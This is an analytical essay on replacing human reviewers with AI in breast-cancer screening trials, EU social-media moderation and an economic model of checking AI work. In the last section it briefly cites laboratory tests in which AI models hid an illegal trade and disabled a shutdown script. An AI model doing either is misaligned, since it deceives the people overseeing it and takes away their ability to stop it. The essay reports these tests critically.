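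European guidelines recommend double reading because a second reader finds cancers that the first one missed. According to a meta-analysis cited by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the gain is about 0.44 cancers per 1,000 women. At 50 mammograms an hour, finding each additional cancer takes about 45 hours of second reading, in a specialty that is short of staff in many countries.

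AI can reduce this work in three main ways. It can sort mammograms by risk, so that only suspicious ones get a second radiologist. It can serve as the second reader for every woman. Or it can clear the lowest-risk mammograms by itself, so that no radiologist sees them. The first two still require a radiologist to read every mammogram, which limits the saving to about half.

### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence comes from the MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial, which tested sorting by risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites to double reading or to reading with AI support.

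In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above they first looked at the images unaided and then switched on marks around suspicious areas. They were told to recall any woman in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read.

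Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report these results:

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cases sent to a consensus meeting | 2,023 | 1,958 |

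Radiologists in the AI group did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. They recalled 83 more women but had only seven more false positives.

The software both sorted the mammograms and marked suspicious areas, so the trial can't show which of these raised detection. The scores may also have raised detection by helping radiologists decide where to concentrate. Lång and colleagues hoped the scores would make radiologists less suspicious of low-risk mammograms and more suspicious of high-risk ones.

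### Cancers that appear between screenings

Detecting more cancers does not prove that less human reading is safe, because some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the woman. If a new method found 80 more of these but missed 20 dangerous ones that the old method would have found, the count would still rise by 60.

Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there isn't one. These tend to be more aggressive and more often fatal than cancers found at screening, according to *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*. Not all are reading errors, since in earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, only 20 to 30 percent had left highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

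MASAI's researchers decided in advance to accept at most 20 percent more interval cancers with AI. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 with double reading (about 93 women). Allowing for chance, the true difference could range from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, so the upper end of the range was just inside the limit.

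Some news reports, including ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, described a 12 percent reduction in interval cancers, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The trial supports the more modest claim that AI-supported screening causes at most about 32 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women and may well cause none. It also found about 140 more cancers per 100,000 women at screening.

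Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent. This increase is hard to interpret because sensitivity goes up whenever screening finds more cancers, including harmless ones. Even if the interval cancer rate had stayed the same, the AI group's 338 detected cancers would have raised sensitivity to 78.4 percent.

The 76 additional cancers found at screening far outnumber the 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, and others perhaps never. The evidence on how dangerous they were is mixed. Both groups had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the kind most likely to be harmless, but 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers in the AI group were grade I, the least aggressive. If radiologists are finding dangerous cancers earlier,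 there should be fewer advanced cancers at the next round of screening.

The trial also had favorable conditions. All the readers were from one hospital unit, most had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The trial used one AI product and one make of X-ray machine.

### Readings for 100,000 women

MASAI's rates give the following count for a program that screens 100,000 women. Each consensus meeting counts as two readings, because two radiologists reassess the case.

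| Readings | Double reading | MASAI's arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Second reader | 100,000 | 7,200 |
| Second reader when the AI gave no score | – | 700 |
| Consensus meetings | 7,400 | 7,600 |
| Total | 207,400 | 115,500 |

The arrangement saves about 92,000 readings. At the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, this comes to about 1,840 hours, slightly more than a year's work for one radiologist. The researchers did not measure time directly, and discussing a case in a meeting probably takes longer than an ordinary reading. If each radiologist spent three minutes on each such case, the saving in hours would be 42 percent instead of 44.

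Better software could hardly reduce the workload further. Even if the AI never triggered a second reading, the total would only fall to about 107,600, 48 percent below double reading. Nearly all of these would be first readings, which the arrangement still requires for everyone.

### The costs that remain

For the same 100,000 women, MASAI's arrangement leads to about 150 more recalls and 110 more consensus meetings. About 140 of the extra recalls would find a cancer, which adds treatment costs and some risk of treating a harmless cancer. On the trial's figures, false positives would rise by only about nine, but the uncertainty is large enough that the rise could be 160.

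Radiologists kept recalls down by overruling the software. They recalled only 39 percent of the women whose mammograms it placed in its highest risk category. If all of these women had been recalled automatically, total recalls in the AI group would have been 36 percent higher.

If a radiologist costs $150 an hour, or $3 per reading, the 0.92 readings that the arrangement saves per woman are worth $2.76. A screening program that paid more than this per woman for the software would lose money on reading, and would have to justify the price by the additional cancers found.

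Screening programs also have to monitor the software, because its behavior varies between places and versions. The makers set up Transpara to give about a tenth of mammograms the top score of 10, but in MASAI only 7.2 percent got one. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that a newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1 percent for the version in the trial. A program that installs the newer version, however, is no longer using the system that the trial tested. MASAI's researchers plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions on them.

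Reanalyzing old images can't show how radiologists will respond to a new version of the AI. Interval cancers are rare and take two years to count. In a program of 100,000 women with about 170 interval cancers, chance alone can move the number by 15 percent in either direction, so one year's figures would not reliably show a 10 percent rise.

### Voluntary use in Germany

PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, was much larger than MASAI. It covered 461,818 women screened by 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, so the study tested AI as an aid to double reading, not as a substitute for one of the radiologists.

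The software, Vara, tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature displayed an alert and marked the area. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI software or their usual program. The AI group consisted of the women for whom at least one reader had used the AI software. Some radiologists went through the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the rest, which the researchers had not expected. As a result, the comparison group had a larger share of suspicious mammograms.

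Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to cases that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal. The correction made a big difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as recorded | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, as recorded | 44.5 | 38.4 |
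| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The study's main result, 17.6 percent more cancers found without more recalls, depends on this correction. In the uncorrected figures, the AI group had only about 7 percent more cancers found and 16 percent more recalls. The AI group had the easier mammograms, so its higher recall rate probably reflects which radiologists liked to use the software.

The correction is reasonable, but it can adjust only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist glanced at a difficult mammogram and chose a program for that reason, the data would not show it. Random assignment would have avoided this problem. The researchers tested their method on a made-up treatment that should have had no effect and estimated almost none, but the margin of error was about 11 percentage points either way, so a smaller bias could remain.

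The reading times have a similar weakness. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not time the comparison group, so the difference doesn't show how much time the tag saved, if any. The researchers planned to count interval cancers over two to three years of follow-up.

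### AI as the second reader, and a larger trial

In Stockholm, the ScreenTrustCAD study tested AI as a reader of mammograms from 55,581 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI could send a case to the consensus discussion even if neither of them had flagged it. The researchers could then work out what each combination of readers would have found. According to Eisemann and colleagues, one radiologist with AI would have found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, with 4 percent fewer recalls.

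Fredrik Strand, the study's senior author, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that AI could now "assist and replace radiologist reads". The study supports this for the second reading, but each radiologist knew that a colleague would look at the same images, and people may read differently when they are the only reader.

Hernström and colleagues note that some screening programs had already begun using AI by early 2025. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, cites a study without random assignment in which reading fell by 34 percent, false positives fell by 32 percent, and detection rose by 17 percent. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

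The United Kingdom's own trial, EDITH, started in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and has not yet reported results. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* described an earlier plan to start in April 2025 and test five AI products. University of Warwick's *EDITH* gives a target of 660,000 women at 30 screening centers. According to University of Warwick's *EDITH Participant Information Sheet* (2026), researchers will randomly assign women to standard double reading or to one of two uses of AI. In one, the AI looks for missed cancers after a human expert has read the images, and in the other it examines the images before the experts do. With so many centers, EDITH can show whether results like MASAI's hold outside one experienced hospital unit.

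The National Health Service will change its screening only if AI proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (张, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The UK screens about 2.1 million women a year, according to the same report. If MASAI's arrangement saved as much reading time per woman there, it would free about 39,000 hours a year, the work of about 23 full-time radiologists. That would be useful but not transformative, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* warns that the trial will not meet the immediate need for more staff.

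### Clearing mammograms without a radiologist

Much larger savings would require AI to clear some women alone. Lång and colleagues' figures for the AI group, from the trial's first 80,000 participants, suggest what this would involve:

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

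At 50 readings an hour, a radiologist spends about 100 hours on low-risk mammograms for each cancer found, more than twice as long as ordinary second reading takes to find an additional cancer. If the AI cleared mammograms scoring 1 to 7 without a radiologist, the number of readings per 100,000 women would fall from 115,500 to fewer than 40,000, about 81 percent below double reading. The program would miss about 15 cancers that radiologists now find, though this estimate rests on only six cases and the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 33. Even 33 would be far fewer than the roughly 140 additional cancers that MASAI's arrangement found.

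PRAIM's figures are similar. Radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 mammograms tagged as normal, or about one in 5,800. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal in the AI group, detection would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the comparison group, and recalls 15 percent lower.

Both calculations count only the cancers that radiologists found, and radiologists may look less carefully when they know the software has tagged a mammogram as normal. In PRAIM, they found one cancer per 7,700 normal-tagged mammograms when at least one of the two readers used the AI software, and one per 4,300 when neither did. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the gap, and radiologists may have picked easier cases to read with AI. But the tag may also have led them to miss some cancers, in which case the calculations understate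 how many the software misses.

Radiologists also act on information not in the image. In MASAI's first report, about a quarter of the recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9 were due to symptoms the women had mentioned, such as a lump. A screening program that let AI clear these women would need someone else to follow up on their symptoms.

Removing the last radiologist might not save money. Wang (2026), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore*, modeled the lifetime costs of screening 10,000 women. One radiologist with AI cost about $316,000 less than two radiologists. AI alone cost about $1.35 million more than two radiologists and produced more false positives, although it brought the greatest health benefit. The result depended most on how often the AI wrongly flagged healthy women, so a modest reduction in those errors could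 change the ranking.

Only a trial in which some women's mammograms have no human reader can show how many more interval cancers would result. EDITH will not show this, because at least one radiologist will read every mammogram.

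## Social media moderation, where many errors are corrected on appeal

Unlike breast screening programs, large social media platforms often act before a person has reviewed the case, and a reviewer may see a removed post only if the user objects. Losing a holiday photo is a nuisance, but people who lose an account can be cut off from their friends or their income.

### From upload to outside review

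Typically, software scores each post and immediately removes it if the score passes a threshold, while less certain cases can go to a reviewer. Reviewers also see posts that people report. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets anyone report content they believe is illegal. It gives priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", organizations national regulators have recognized as experts. Snapchat says people handle all of these reports without automation.

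Platforms initiate most removals themselves, usually to enforce their own terms rather than the law. In the first half of 2025, 99 percent of moderation decisions enforced those terms, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). When a platform makes a moderation error, it has therefore usually misapplied its own rules.

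When a platform removes a post, EU law requires it to give the user its reasons and send a record to a public database. The user can then appeal to the platform, which may not decide the complaint by software alone. If software removed the post, the appeal may be the first time a person looks at it.

A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. The user fills in a free online form, and staff check that the case is eligible, which rules out cases involving copyright or child abuse images, among others. They then ask the platform for the post and compare it with the platform's rules. Their decision is not binding and takes 65 days on average, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*.

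In December 2025, a photographer from Czechia appealed to the Centre after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The photographer had blurred the nipples, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026. The correction took about three months, a delay that would make restoring a post about current news nearly useless.

People can also challenge a platform's decision to leave a post up. This matters because the post's author won't appeal when the software misses a violation.

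### Accuracy figures that don't compare

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how accurate their automated moderation is. Their reports for the second half of 2025 were the first in a common EU format. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the reports of the eight largest social media platforms. The first three columns of figures below are the platforms' own. The last column, calculated from them, shows how common violations must have been among the items the platform counted.

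| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | no possible value |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
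| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube, ads | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

YouTube's figures for user content can all be correct if violations are rare, although they look contradictory. If its software examined a million items, of which about 10,800 broke the rules, a recall of 0.15 percent would mean that it found only 16 of them. A precision of 86 percent would mean that it also flagged about three harmless items. It would still be right about nearly all of the 989,200 harmless items, so its accuracy would be 98.9 percent.

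The same reasoning gives the last column of the table. For every violation, a system with recall R and precision P misses 1 − R violations and raises R(1 − P)/P false alarms on average. If its accuracy is A, then

share of violations = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

The recall of 0.15 percent, though, is probably not the share of all violations that YouTube's software catches. YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative in those six months. If software had taken all of them, and they covered 0.15 percent of all violations, people in the EU would have posted around 20 billion violating items, or about 40 for each of YouTube's monthly users there.

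Snapchat must have used different items, or different definitions, for at least one of its three figures. A recall of 95 percent means that missed violations were at most 5 percent of all items, and a precision of 94 percent means that wrong flags were at most 6 percent. Together, these errors could make up at most 11 percent of the software's decisions, but an accuracy of 84 percent means that 16 percent were wrong.

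TikTok's recall of 93.8 percent equals the share of violating content that it says its software handled without human review. If this is not a coincidence, TikTok's "recall" measures how much of the content it acted on was handled by software instead of people, and leaves out violations that nobody found.

The platforms also seem to have tested their software on very different collections of items. X and YouTube report almost the same accuracy, but about three-quarters of the items behind X's figure must have been violations. Software that flagged nothing would score about 25 percent on X's items and 98.9 percent on YouTube's. Facebook's recall of 52 percent is much lower than Pinterest's 93 percent, but Facebook may have counted more of the violations its software missed. A regulator could not use this table to rank the platforms.

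The common format was meant to show accuracy in each of the EU's 24 official languages, since a good average can hide poor results in a language with few speakers. Only Facebook and Instagram reported figures for all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead.

The 630 million records that the eight platforms sent to the EU's public database in those six months don't make clear how much moderation is automatic. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but labeled none of their database records as fully automated. X labeled nearly all of its records as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible because X had usually acted on the day the content appeared.

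### About 2.5 million mistakes in six months

TikTok's figures do allow a rough estimate of how many posts a platform removes by mistake. It removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, as Social Media Today (2026) reports. Software handled 93.8 percent of the violating content without human review, and TikTok says that 97.6 percent of these automated decisions were "confirmed as correct". Applied to the removals, those shares give

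112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million

mistaken removals, or nearly 14,000 a day. Not all of them were videos. The total also covers livestreams, ads, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

The estimate depends on what "confirmed" means. If TikTok rechecked a random sample, 2.5 million is a fair estimate of all mistakes. If it counted every removal as correct unless an appeal succeeded, the true number is higher. TikTok's worldwide figures give some reason to suspect that it is higher. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175.3 million videos and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8 percent, twice the error rate in the EU report. However, the two figures cover different countries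 and kinds of content, and the worldwide one includes videos removed by people rather than software.

Checking every automated removal would be expensive but possible. At an assumed 20 seconds each, the 105 million automated removals in the EU would take about 584,000 hours, or six months' work for about 690 full-time staff. Each reviewer would find a mistake about every 14 minutes. Reviewing only appeals is much more efficient, because users have already picked out the likely mistakes. If 30 percent of appeals succeed, a reviewer working at the same pace needs just over a minute to find each mistake.

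Relying on appeals is cheap for the platform. But as with spam folders, users search for the mistakes without pay, and the ones they don't report remain uncorrected.

### Why reversal rates overstate the error rate

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed to platforms against 165 million decisions, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission. This does not mean that platforms get 30 percent of all their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case.

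Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 2.4 percent of them by mistake. Users appeal one in five of the mistaken removals and one in 100 of the correct ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Removed by mistake | Removed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 24,000 | 976,000 |
| Appeals | 4,800 | 9,760 |
| Posts restored | 4,800 | 0 |
| Posts still removed | 19,200 | 976,000 |

A third of the appeals succeed, a share nearly 14 times the error rate. Yet four out of five mistakes, or 19,200 posts, remain uncorrected and do not appear in the appeal statistics.

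The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of mistakes for each correct decision:

odds that an appeal succeeds = odds that a removal is a mistake × k

where k is how many times likelier a wronged user is to appeal than a user whose post really broke the rules. If TikTok's 2.4 percent error rate applied to all platforms, a reversal rate of 30 percent would mean that k was about 17. That is plausible, since people who knowingly break a rule have little reason to appeal. But if k were only 3, the same reversal rate would mean that 12.5 percent of decisions were mistakes. Nobody can work out the error rate from the reversal rate without knowing who appeals.

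Most people don't appeal. The 165 million appeals average about 41 million per half-year, while the eight largest social media platforms alone sent the EU database 630 million records of decisions in the second half of 2025. On those figures, fewer than one decision in 15 leads to an appeal. Some users don't notice that their post has been removed, and others don't think a comment is worth appealing over. A platform can also show a post to fewer people, a practice known as shadow banning, and the author may never find out.

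The number of reversals is a poor measure of moderation quality because it depends partly on how easy it is to appeal. A platform that hid its appeal button would reverse fewer decisions and might look more accurate than one that made appeals easy. The 50 million reversals are better evidence of the minimum number of errors, since the platforms themselves changed those decisions.

Checking a random sample of removals would show much more. If experts rechecked 2,000 removals and found 48 mistakes, the true error rate, including removals nobody had appealed, would probably be between 1.8 and 3.2 percent. Repeating this for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take 48,000 checks, or about 270 hours at 20 seconds each. Difficult posts would take longer, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of the time needed to check everything.

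### Cases that reach an outside body

Cases that reach Appeals Centre Europe are even less typical. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of the nearly 3,000 cases whose content it reviewed between April 2025 and March 2026. The rate depended on the kind of dispute:

| Dispute | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platform left content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
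| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

In about half of the reviewed cases, someone had reported a post as hate speech and the platform had left it up. The Centre disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of these, so the overall figure of 59 percent reflects missed violations in one difficult category more than wrongful removals. But other outside bodies have had similar results. The European Commission reports that such bodies overturned 52 percent of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025.

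These rates are evidence that platforms often misjudge the disputed cases that outsiders see, but they don't measure how often platforms misjudge ordinary posts. Even in disputed cases, a disagreement may only mean that two people read a vague rule differently.

In most cases, the Centre never saw the content. It ruled for the user by default in 7,378 cases because the platform had not sent the material within 30 days. Counting these default rulings would raise the share of overturned decisions to 88 percent, but nobody had examined whether those users were right.

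The problem is worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible, but the Appeals Centre received the relevant content in time to decide fewer than 150 on their merits. Platforms sometimes said they couldn't find the content, or sent the user's profile description instead. A default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore the account, and the Centre still lacks consistent data on whether platforms carry out its decisions.

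### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta long used both software and human reviewers, many of whom worked for contractors. In March 2026 it announced that it would introduce more advanced AI "over the next few years", using each system once it had consistently done better than existing methods (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes the tools as built on large language models. Meta also said it would rely less on outside vendors. According to Bloomberg, these have included Accenture.

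In one early test, Meta's new system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The first result is more impressive, because lowering the threshold for flagging content would not have produced both gains. But Meta gave no error rates or sample sizes, so outsiders can't tell whether mistakes fell from 10 percent to 4 or from 1 percent to 0.4. The company also said the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how well they moderate each language.

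Meta promised that people would still make the most serious decisions. According to *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta compares each system with its most experienced reviewers before using it, and people make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation, responded within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better moderation in neglected languages and people doing less of the disturbing work. They warned that AI still handles sarcasm, humor and coded language poorly. They also urged Meta to publish its test results for different cultures and conflict zones, and to accept independent oversight.

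In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some on the integrity teams that deal with harmful content, according to *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an article by the campaign group APC.

In June the Financial Times reported that the change was moving quickly. 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, cites four people familiar with the plans, who said that language models had taken over about half of the requests for human review that year and that human review of some kinds of content might fall by more than 90 percent. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, cites Axios for a statement from Meta that AI did half of its content review, so the 50 percent figure is fairly solid. Hutchinson's headline about replacing 90 percent of staff is not well supported, because the reported goal concerned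 review requests for certain content, not jobs.

Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta's rollout of AI moderation was too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta had too few measures of how well the models worked. Meta rejected these criticisms, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). It also denied that the aim was to save money, although the change could reportedly save billions of dollars a year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta pointed to better quality instead.

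Heise online reports that Meta's models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. As people review less, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to train its models on or test them against. It could pay experts to judge a sample, but it would need to keep enough of them in each language.

By July, people were publicly complaining about wrongful account bans. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only to AI. If so, Meta was not keeping its promise that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Individual complaints can't show how common these problems were.

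### Fewer mistakes, or fewer people to correct them

On November 25 the Guardian published accounts from several unnamed Meta employees. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's report that one employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. That employee had tried several times to raise a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team was gone, according to *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Employees also said that the AI often removed legitimate posts, especially in languages other than English, and that wronged users found it harder to reach anyone who could help.

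Employees can reliably say whether their colleagues are still there, but they are less able to judge the overall error rate, because most of the cases that reach them are ones in which something has gone wrong.

The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). The monthly rate was about six times higher in 2026, but the count depends on how many people know about the group and report to it, and some of the takedowns may have been correct.

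In a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10 percent more violations. It had given the same figures in June. Only Meta has measured people and AI on the same task, so its figures are better evidence about average accuracy than the employees' accounts. But Meta has an interest in the result and has not published the test. The systems could also do better on average but worse in some languages, which is where employees said the problems were.

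Meta and its employees could both be right. If the AI makes 13 percent fewer mistakes per decision but makes over 15 percent more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises.

Mistakes may also last longer. Suppose human reviewers would make 100 mistakes and appeals would correct 40, leaving 60. If the AI makes 87 on the same posts but smaller teams correct only 25 on appeal, 62 remain. Meta's test compared first decisions, so it didn't measure the mistakes users are left with after appeals. To settle the argument, Meta would have to publish an estimate, based on a random sample, of how many wrongful removals remain after a set period, such as a month.

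The Oversight Board may be able to check some of this. In October it began research on moderation with language models, using early, confidential access to Meta's system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public for advice, including on when to send cases to people and how to audit the models. The Board intends its report to guide the whole industry, but outsiders can use it to judge Meta's claims only if it includes test results.

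### TikTok's shrinking front line

TikTok is making a similar change. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that the company announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. Lynda Ouazar, who worked as a TikTok moderator for three years, told Elton that the job meant watching pornography, terrorist material, rapes and self-harm. Sparing people from this is a benefit of automation, even if the software moderates less well than people do.

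In the second quarter of 2026 TikTok removed more than 188 million videos worldwide, over 97 percent of them automatically, compared with 87 percent in the last quarter of 2025. If TikTok counted both quarters the same way, the number of videos removed with human involvement fell from about 23 million to fewer than 6 million in half a year.

The share of removals made by software can rise even if the software has not improved. If software removes 87 harmful videos and human moderators remove 13, the automated share is 87 percent. If the company then lays off most of its moderators and the rest find only three, while the software still removes 87, the share rises to 97 percent and ten harmful videos stay up.

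Automated removals at TikTok rose by about 20 percent, or 30 million videos, so the software evidently did more. But those 30 million may not include the kind of videos that moderators used to find. Ouazar described the moderators' job as protecting the public from what the software misses. As with the road cameras, only a random sample of what the software left up would show how much such material now stays online.

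## AI as the checker, and laws that require a person

If language models can judge social media posts, they can also check other AI systems' work, and people might eventually have nothing left to review. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that AI can't safely take over this checking. They expect the time people have for it to limit how much useful work the economy gets from AI, however cheap AI becomes.

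### Two costs that move apart

In their model, the cost of automating a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and knowledge. Both keep growing, so the cost falls fast. The cost of having an expert check the result is

wt / S

where w is the expert's wage, S is the expert's experience, and t is the time until events show whether the work was right. That time ranges from milliseconds for a program that fails to compile to years for a venture capital investment. Experience lowers the cost, because a seasoned expert can often spot a bad result before it plays out. But if an expert with twice the experience earns three times as much, that expert's check costs 50 percent more.

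A firm automates a task when AI costs less than a worker, and pays for a check only if the check costs less than the firm is willing to spend on safety. This gives four kinds of task:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | AI does the work and people check it | AI does the work unchecked |
| Expensive to automate | People do the work and can check it | People do the work, and nobody can afford to check it |

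As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. No similar trend moves them from the right-hand column to the left, so the amount of unchecked AI work grows. Murray points out in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that firms have so far used AI mostly for things that people can check quickly, such as summaries, images and code.

In the model, the harm from unchecked work depends on how much of it there is and how far the AI has strayed from what people want. If AI output grows tenfold while the share that people check falls from 50 to 10 percent, unchecked output grows 18-fold. Total harm then rises unless the AI goes wrong at least 18 times less often. Catalini and colleagues assume that AI instead strays further as checking falls behind. They cite laboratory tests in which models concealed an illegal trade or disabled a shutdown script. Those tests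 are evidence that such behavior is possible, but not that it becomes more common when people check less.

Checking also doesn't have to keep pace with output if the work is uniform. If about 3,000 checked items contain no errors, that rules out an error rate of one in 1,000, whether the system produces a hundred thousand items a year or a billion. The three researchers agree that firms will turn to sampling, but they expect the verified share to fall once there is more output than checkers have time to review. Their view is too pessimistic for invoices or weather bulletins, where a good sample is strong evidence about the rest. It is more convincing for AI agents that carry out long, one-off projects, because ten sound business strategies are weak evidence about the eleventh.

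### Where future checkers come from

The supply of capable checkers may shrink too. In the model, people gain expertise from study and practice, and the two multiply, so study without practice produces no expertise. If study and practice have equal weight, cutting practice by 90 percent cuts new expertise by 68 percent. Junior staff get much of their practice from routine work, which firms can automate early. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop.

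However, practice can also come from simulations rather than paid work, and the model includes these but gives them less weight if they are unrealistic. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that AI exercises could compress years of work experience into months, though this is a forecast. Losing routine work can even keep experts in a job, as happened when METEO took over Canada's routine weather translation.

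Experts who check AI output may also make themselves replaceable, because their corrections become training data for the next version. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. An expert who refuses such work gains little, since a competitor will take the fee and supply the same corrections. Meta's moderation models, which learned partly from reviewers' decisions on appeals, fit this description. But this also weakens the overall argument, because if corrections can teach a model to do experts' work, they might also teach it to check that work, which would ease the shortage of checkers.

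### An AI editor for machine translation

Catalini and colleagues accept that AI checking would be very cheap. They object that an AI checker will have the same blind spots as the AI it checks, so firms would trust the output more even though it was no more accurate. Their model assumes a large penalty for this but doesn't measure it. Experiments with AI checkers have had more mixed results.

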